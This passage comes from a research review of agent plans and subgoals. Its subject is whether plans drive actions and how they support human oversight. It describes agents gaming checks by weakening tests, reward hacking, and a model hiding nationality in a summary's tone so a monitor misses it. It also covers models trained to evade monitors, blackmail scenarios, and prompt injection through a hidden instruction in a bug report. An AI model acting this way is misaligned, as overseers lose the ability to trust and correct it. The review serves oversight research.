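When the model chose the executor itself, it usually did worse than if it had used the best single executor for every task. To test whether the choices suited the tasks, Oota and colleagues shuffled them randomly among tasks, keeping each model's total for each executor the same. Success rates stayed within the range expected by chance for all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 72.1 per cent of tasks with its own choices and 74.5 per cent with shuffled ones.

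The models seem to prefer certain kinds of plan largely regardless of the task. In its unenforced ALFWorld runs, DeepSeek-V4 chose a sequential plan for at least 107 of 134 tasks, even though it did far better with search. The prompt may encourage this, because it defines the four modes and asks which one best describes how the agent should organize its work, without any record of how well each executor performs. Household tasks also look sequential on paper. Having a language model rate the plans wouldn't solve the problem, because such ratings had almost no correlation with success.

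There may also be little difference for the model to detect in which mode suits each task. DeepSeek-V4 solves 95 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with at least one of the four executors, but three attempts with the search executor alone solve 98 per cent, so the apparent benefit of matching modes to tasks could come entirely from extra attempts. Finding the executor that suits a given model and benchmark overall matters more. Showing the models eight example tasks with the mode that had worked for each raised success by up to 16 points, mostly by changing which modes they generally chose. Letting them reason for longer before choosing did not reliably help.

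### Changing the plan to see whether the action changes

The most direct evidence on whether plans cause agents' actions comes from Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*. They chose moments in customer-service and office tasks when an agent could usefully look up either of two records first. They gave the agent a plan that put record A first, the same plan with record B first, or no plan. On the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9 per cent of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9 per cent with no plan and 0.3 per cent with the B-first plan.

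Someone who only removed the A-first plan would see a change of 6 points and might conclude that the agent ignores its plan. Switching the priority changes the choice by 90.6 points. The two results are compatible:

$$\underbrace{90.9-0.3}_{\text{switching}} = \underbrace{(90.9-84.9)}_{\text{removing the A-first plan}} + \underbrace{(84.9-0.3)}_{\text{default against the B-first plan}}$$

Across two models and three sets of tasks, switching the plan changed the agent's choice by 67 to 99 points, while removing the A-first plan changed it by 6 to 24. Removal had a smaller effect because the agent would mostly have chosen A without the plan.

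The default choice depended partly on the order in which the records were listed. When Li and colleagues reversed that order in a separate experiment, Luna's rate of choosing the same retail record without a plan fell from 96.7 per cent to zero. With a plan, Luna followed the stated priority in either order.

These plans controlled the next lookup but had little effect on the final result. In 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan ranged from 19 points lower to 8 points higher than without one, and the retail and airline differences were all compatible with zero. The plans only specified which of two useful records to read first, so there was little reason to expect a large effect.

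*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested whether a plan's content matters for success by comparing real plans with shuffled "sham" plans. On 23 retail tasks with four models, the real plan raised success by 7.2 points over the sham, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The sham differed from no added plan by only 1.9 points, with an interval that included zero, so extra text in the prompt probably doesn't explain the gain.

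### How long the effect lasts

A language subgoal is supposed to govern several actions, and an effect on the next one is not enough to show that it does. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for a lasting effect inside the model. They had Llama 3.1 70B write a plan during ALFWorld tasks and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute, before each action. They then replayed the same history with the plan removed and compared the two hidden states, $h_A$ and $h_B$:

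$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

A contrast of 0 means the two point in the same direction. The contrast averaged 0.45 at the first action after the plan and 0.11 at the second, so most of the difference disappeared after one action.

The shrinking contrast doesn't mean that the model forgot the plan, because both histories still contained the first action and the reasoning written with it. If the plan had led the agent to write "I need to go to the sink", that sentence was also in the version without the plan. The pattern varies by model, and with Qwen3 the contrast grew over the run.

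In a separate test, Mehta and Datta removed most of an agent's history from its prompt. Llama completed 57 per cent of ALFWorld runs with the full history and 22 per cent with only the standing instructions and the last four messages. When the shortened prompt also included the plan, it completed 21 per cent. The agent evidently needed other information more than the plan, perhaps which countertops it had already searched.

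In another test on 30 tasks, putting the plan back into the prompt during the run changed the number of solved tasks by at most one. Liu and colleagues found that reminders helped, but theirs repeated a well-tested workflow during long software repairs. A household agent's own plan may be out of date by the time the prompt repeats it.

The effect of written reasoning also depends on how strongly the model already favors an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The transplanted reasoning had a substantial effect on which action the model preferred, but a smaller one once the model's preference was already strong. This is consistent with plans mattering most when an agent has several reasonable options.

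### Swapping the object in a robot's reasoning

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, edited the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes a short text about the scene and its immediate goal before each group of ten movements. Given the instruction "turn on the stove", it might write that it needs to rotate the stove's knob. The researchers replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, changing "stove" to "cream cheese box", for example. Each row of the table covers 600 simulated attempts at ten tasks, scored on the original task.

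| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

With the same wrong instruction, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, and it helped on all ten tasks. The robot saw the same scene in both cases, so the reasoning must have influenced its movements. But correct reasoning did not fully make up for the wrong instruction. A gap of 38 points remained, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted 5 to 15. The policy reads both the instruction and its own reasoning, and the two conflicted. In π0.5, the executor receives the subtask without the overall request, so a wrong subtask might do more damage there.

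Wrong reasoning did much less harm on three other sets of tasks, lowering success by 3 to 6 points. In those tasks the scene, or a goal common to the whole set, determines more of what the robot should do. The ten tasks in the table all take place in one scene, so only words can identify the goal. Similarly, in the customer-service experiments, a plan made little difference when the agent would have done the same thing without it.

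Conflicting text might confuse the robot, so a drop in success doesn't establish that it pursued the wrong object. Trinh and colleagues inspected five attempts in which the instruction was correct but the reasoning was wrong. Two failed, and in both the robot went for the object named in the reasoning. They also cite an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which corrections based on human feedback raised another robot policy's success on its hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent.

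Experiments that use artificial edits can also underestimate how much a model's own words matter. *Thought Branches*, a 2025 study of language-model reasoning, tested edits to a model's reasoning in scenarios where it might resort to blackmail. Inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences taken from other contexts, had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Having the model regenerate the passage until it wrote something different had a much larger effect, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A model may correct for an inserted sentence that doesn't fit. "Turn on the cream cheese box" is an obvious misfit, so the 21-point drop from wrong reasoning could understate how much the robot relies on its own reasoning.

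## What readable subgoals offer to human oversight

A person who reads an agent's plan can object before the agent has changed anything. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of people who supervise coding agents, found that developers concentrated their effort in planning so they could expose wrong assumptions before the agent wrote any code.

### Four uses of one plan

In the settings-page bug described earlier, "Enable alerts" switches itself off after a refresh. The agent's subgoals are to find the cause, write a test for the bug, correct the code and make the tests pass. It can make the tests pass honestly, by correcting the name that the page sends to the server, but it can also do so by weakening the new test to check only for the message "Saved" without reloading the page.

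An overseer can use this plan in four ways:

- Approve it before the agent acts. The user reads the plan and adds "without changing what the test checks".
- Check actions against the current subgoal. If the agent edits the test while its subgoal is "find the cause", a monitor (a program or another model that watches the agent) stops it.
- Reward approved steps during training. An overseer scores the new test for how useful it is likely to be, and the agent earns that score whether or not its code later passes.
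- Fix the plan before the agent reads anything a stranger may have written. Suppose the bug report comes from a public website and contains a hidden instruction to upload the project's passwords. The planner hasn't read the report, so the plan has no upload step, and the program refuses to run one.

The argument that reading plans gives people real control has four premises:

1. The plan governs the actions.
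2. The plan mentions what matters.
3. A person or monitor can judge it in the time available.
4. Training doesn't push the plan to look good.

An agent that weakens the test has still done what its plan says, because the plan left out that crucial choice. The first premise can therefore hold while oversight fails.

### From an approved plan to finished code

Agents often skip or reorder the steps of a plan that no program enforces. They have a better record of keeping particular commitments in the plan, which may matter more to a reviewer than the order of the steps. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked 16 developers to plan two new features for a bookmark manager. Each developer planned one feature in the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other with the Waypoint extension, which lays the plan out as a document with marked assumptions, decisions and checks. The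 agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without supervision.

The researchers traced 51 requests that developers had added to the plans, and the agents carried out 42 of them. They completed 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the built-in plan modes. Clearer plans may not fully explain the difference, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to verify each check and record the evidence.

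Six of the seven requests that agents dropped under the built-in modes concerned tests, final verification or working in small increments. A reader can spot these more easily in a plan than in working software. One developer asked the agent to check the final result against every requirement. The agent included that step when it restated the plan but never carried it out. Another agent left out the planned web and mobile changes, yet its code passed every test the researchers had written.

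Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and reviewed it instead of the code. Some also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. If the agent weakens a test, neither check reveals it, because the plan was to "make the tests pass" and they do pass.

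### Holding the agent to its plan

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked, so software mostly has to check actions against a plan. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner receives only the user's instruction and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a reference set of actions from them. When the agent tries to act, the system first checks whether the tool and parameters exactly match an action in that set. A web page with hidden instructions can mislead the agent but can't change the reference set, because the planner never reads the page.

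Some agents enforce the restriction in code. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted planner decides which tool calls the task requires before the agent reads any untrusted content, and a monitor allows only those calls. In a prompt injection attack, text the agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) explains that planning first gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning that the attacker's text can't change the sequence of operations because the sequence is fixed before the agent reads it. Here the first premise holds because the program enforces it, regardless of how much the plan influences the model.

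The protection covers which operations run, but not the data that passes through them. If the plan includes "reply to the person who reported the bug", injected text can still influence the reply. *AgentArmor* (2025) makes this criticism of designs that separate planning from execution. It adds that they can't handle a user who asks the agent to follow instructions in a tool's output, though "follow the steps in the bug report" is an ordinary request. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that if the agent has to find a button by looking at the page, a hostile page can trick it into clicking the wrong thing without altering the plan.

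A fixed plan also rules out the replanning that helped the web agents in *Plan-and-Act*, and it may have to be vague. The planner can't name the file to correct before anyone knows what causes the alerts bug, and a step like "correct the code" permits edits almost anywhere.

A similar tradeoff applies to monitors that check actions against the current subgoal. If the subgoal is narrow, the monitor will block some sensible actions, such as adding a temporary print statement while debugging, but if it is broad, the monitor will let harmful actions through. For example, editing a test is clearly relevant to "make the tests pass", so a monitor that checks only whether an action serves the subgoal will allow the agent to weaken the test. To prevent this, the monitor needs a rule about acceptable means or enough understanding of the code to recognize what the edit does.

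### What plans leave out

Short plans are easier to read, but they are short because they leave out how each step will be done. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a plan mode they built for Microsoft Excel, which limited each plan to seven one-sentence steps with no low-level detail. A step such as "Make the tests pass" would fit this format without showing how the agent would do it.

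Plans also leave out what the agent doesn't know, and a fluent plan gives no sign of these gaps. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners before building Waypoint. One described a plan that left out a network restriction documented in another team's wiki. The restriction made the proposed design impossible. Another practitioner said that some restrictions were undocumented and known only to a colleague.

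Waypoint makes the agent list what it inspected and what it could not reach, and label each assumption as resting on the code, an outside source, a check it will run later, or nothing. This seems to have changed what reviewers asked for. They requested tests or other evidence 20 times with Waypoint, compared with 6 times with the built-in modes, and corrected or added required behavior 15 times, compared with 7. Requests about the plan's presentation fell from 12 with the built-in modes to 7 with Waypoint.

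For the alerts bug, a useful check would be "the switch stays on after a reload, and the test still reloads the page". This is specific enough for a reviewer to accept and a monitor to verify later. But the agent writes the list of assumptions, so the list will omit any that the agent fails to notice or has some reason to hide.

### How carefully people read plans

Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it afterwards. That is reasonable if the inspection happens. One of them spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. Another barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the plan.

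High approval rates are hard to interpret by themselves. Felder and colleagues cite a coding system called HULA, whose users approved 82 per cent of the plans it generated. Careful reviewers would also approve most of the plans if most of them were good.

Better presentation led developers to spend more time on plans. In the main experiment, reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the built-in modes, including the time the agent needed for revisions. Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). They did no better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan, though such a short quiz, given to only 16 people, would miss a modest improvement in understanding. Their extra confidence may still have been justified, since the Waypoint plans led to more tests and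 fewer dropped requests.

The spreadsheet study suggests that people respond better to questions than to plans. Its 24 participants each did one task with the plan mode and one without. Only 10 changed the first plan they saw and only 2 edited it directly, although 14 said they liked being able to. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions, and these answers supplied 44 per cent of everything they told the agent they wanted, while reading the plan prompted only about 8 per cent. The finished spreadsheets were much the same with and without the plan mode.

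When an agent asks a question, it points the user to a decision they would otherwise have to find in the plan. A user who would read "make the tests pass" without noticing a decision would probably answer "May I change what the existing test checks?" This helps only when the agent recognizes that there is something to ask.

### Plausible plans that fail

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 248 people recruited online. An assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed.

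They divided the participants into four groups. One could edit the plan before execution by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another could intervene during execution by approving each action, giving feedback or specifying a different action. A third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Initial plan | Neither | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
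|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book flights | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Editing the plan helped with the currency task, where the plan had put two transactions in one step and the assistant could perform only one action per step. In the alarm task, the plan was already right and participants' edits made it worse. Intervening during execution helped most with the trip, because the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and participants could see the choice and correct it. On average over the six tasks, the four groups did not differ significantly. Involvement made the work more demanding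 and lowered participants' confidence in the stage they were involved in.

Participants trusted flawed plans almost as often as correct ones. Among those who couldn't edit plans, the share who trusted a plan ranged from 79 to 97 per cent across the flawed plans and from 81 to 97 per cent across the correct ones. Letting participants edit the plan did not make their trust more accurate.

These figures somewhat overstate how gullible people were. The researchers counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, but the flawed credit card plan led to the right result 78 per cent of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is stronger evidence of misplaced trust, since at least 80 per cent of people trusted it even though it never worked without editing. Its wording matched the request, and the fault was in how the assistant would turn a step into an action,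 which readers could catch only if they remembered a rule from the tutorial.

Current agents plan far better than GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model, so people should have fewer errors to catch. But people who rarely find an error may also check less carefully. Felder and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes approved more of them over time and commented less.

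### Rewarding steps for what an overseer expects

An overseer can judge the plans of a finished agent, and the same judgment can also serve as a reward during training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose such a reward in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") as a defence against reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want.

While an ordinary agent learns to maximize its return, a MONA agent learns to maximize only what it receives for the current step:

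$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose the agent first writes a test and then writes code that has to pass it. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Overseer's score | Expected later reward | Ordinary total | MONA total |
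|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial test because that test makes the next step easy, while MONA favors the thorough one. Even if the overseer missed the difference and scored both tests at 0.9, MONA would give the agent no incentive to choose the trivial test. MONA can therefore remove the incentive for a hack that nobody has detected.

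Stopping credit at the end of a segment, as HiPER does for actions, would not have this effect. HiPER's critic learns from later rewards, so it would assign a high value to the state in which the test is trivial, and the action that led there would get the credit. MONA uses the overseer's forecast instead of a critic's estimate. Exact potential-based shaping would not help either, because a hack that is the best policy under the given reward would remain the best policy.

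Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the code. An overseer model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for instance because every answer was the same. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

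In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. When a Welsh and an English applicant had identical finances, it described the Welsh one favorably and the English one with doubts. A monitor that read the whole summary almost never flagged it. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

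The third setting was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole for double the reward. An agent that optimized one step at a time did not learn to do this.

Approval has to be based on a forecast, not on the actual result. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each loan summary and scored the summary by the outcome, the hidden signals came back. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) adds that a short horizon is not enough, since the agent will still be drawn to a hack that earns immediate reward.

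An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if its overseer doesn't recognize the strategy's value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. In the grid, when the overseer's forecasts were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. The two experiments with language models had only two steps per episode, so they don't measure how much performance a coding agent would lose over hundreds of steps. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

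The method also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making a step as large as an overseer can evaluate accurately, and no larger. A subgoal is a natural choice of step, but if the step includes everything the agent does under "make the tests pass", the agent can weaken the test within that step. The overseer would then have to judge the edits as well as the subgoal.

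Because MONA rewards approval, the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgment of the current step, as the researchers acknowledge. If the overseer scores subgoals by reading them, training will favor subgoals that read well. A user who later approves the agent's plans will then be relying on text that training has shaped to win approval.

### Training pressure on readable text

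The best evidence on this kind of pressure concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that monitors should read this text for signs of misbehavior. Models that exploited a flaw in their task had often written this explicitly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

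They give two reasons why the text can be revealing. First, a model may need to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, so a long series of dependent steps has to go through the written text at some point. Second, a model may reason in writing out of habit on easier problems that don't require it. This habit is less reliable because training could remove it without making the model worse at its task.

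Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make the reasoning a less faithful record. Rewarding good-looking answers may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. Length penalties may lead the model to omit steps that a monitor needs.

Later experiments support much of this. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the reasoning less informative in all three environments tested. In two of them, it had already become less informative when the model was rewarded only for the task. Keeping the monitor out of the reward therefore helps, but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays useful.

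In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training a model to reason more briefly. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the score on a set of difficult science questions fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training recovered 56 per cent of this loss while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length.

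Their repair rewards reasoning that makes the output easier to predict. The model makes $n$ attempts at the same prompt $x$, each with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. The reward for one attempt is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\Big[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big]$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose that one of four attempts ends with the agent weakening a test. If that output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the bracket comes to $\log(0.8/0.35)$, or about 0.83. If the reasoning gave no hint of what was coming, the output would be equally likely after all four, and the reward would be zero. The method also limits how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning may change, which makes it costly for the model to invent a private code.

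Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small coding model they had trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. The model often failed hidden tests and concealed it. The table shows how well a monitor could identify these cases from the reasoning alone.

| Model | Hacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the repair | 37.4% | 3.9% |
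| After the repair, without the limit | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Training the model just to write more raised detection only to 3.9 per cent, so length explains little of the improvement. Even after the repair, the monitor missed more than 60 per cent of the hacks, so preventing the damage is better than trying to undo it.

### What carries over to subgoals

A long chain of thought can serve as working memory, which forces some of the model's reasoning into the text, but a four-word subgoal holds very little. If the same model writes "make the tests pass" and then acts on it, the model can work out the rest from the failing tests in its transcript. The subgoal would read the same even if the model decided to weaken the test, whether it did so in its later reasoning or without writing anything down, since networks can represent subgoals internally.

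This changes when the executor is separate from the planner. The executor in π0.5 and a new subagent in Claude Code both lack the planner's full context, so the planner's message has to include anything it wants them to do that they wouldn't do anyway. A coordinating agent that intends for a worker to weaken the test must somehow tell it to. Reading the messages between agents is therefore a better check on the planner's intentions than reading a note a model writes to itself. It doesn't check the worker's intentions, since a worker may receive an innocent instruction to "make the tests pass" and weaken the test on its own initiative.

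A message that has to carry information isn't necessarily readable, either. The loan summaries passed the applicant's nationality to the next stage in a form the monitor missed, and this worked even when the decision-making model was a fixed copy that had not trained alongside the writer. A developer could have another model reword each message before the executor reads it. That should remove signals in the tone, but not in the choice of facts.

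The reward that Anwar and colleagues used might also work with the subgoal in place of the reasoning and the actions in place of the output. It would be higher for "make the tests pass by removing the reload check" than for "make the tests pass", because the longer version makes the next edit easier to predict. They tested the reward only on reasoning, and an agent that already avoids stating its intentions might resist it.

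The warning about training pressure applies more strongly to plans than to chains of thought. Developers can leave a chain of thought out of the reward and hide it from the people who rate the model, but users have to see a plan to approve it. Training on their approvals would reward plans for sounding sensible, which methods such as HiPER avoid by giving a subgoal credit for what follows it. In He and colleagues' experiment, people trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones, so an agent trained on such judgments would learn little about which plans work.
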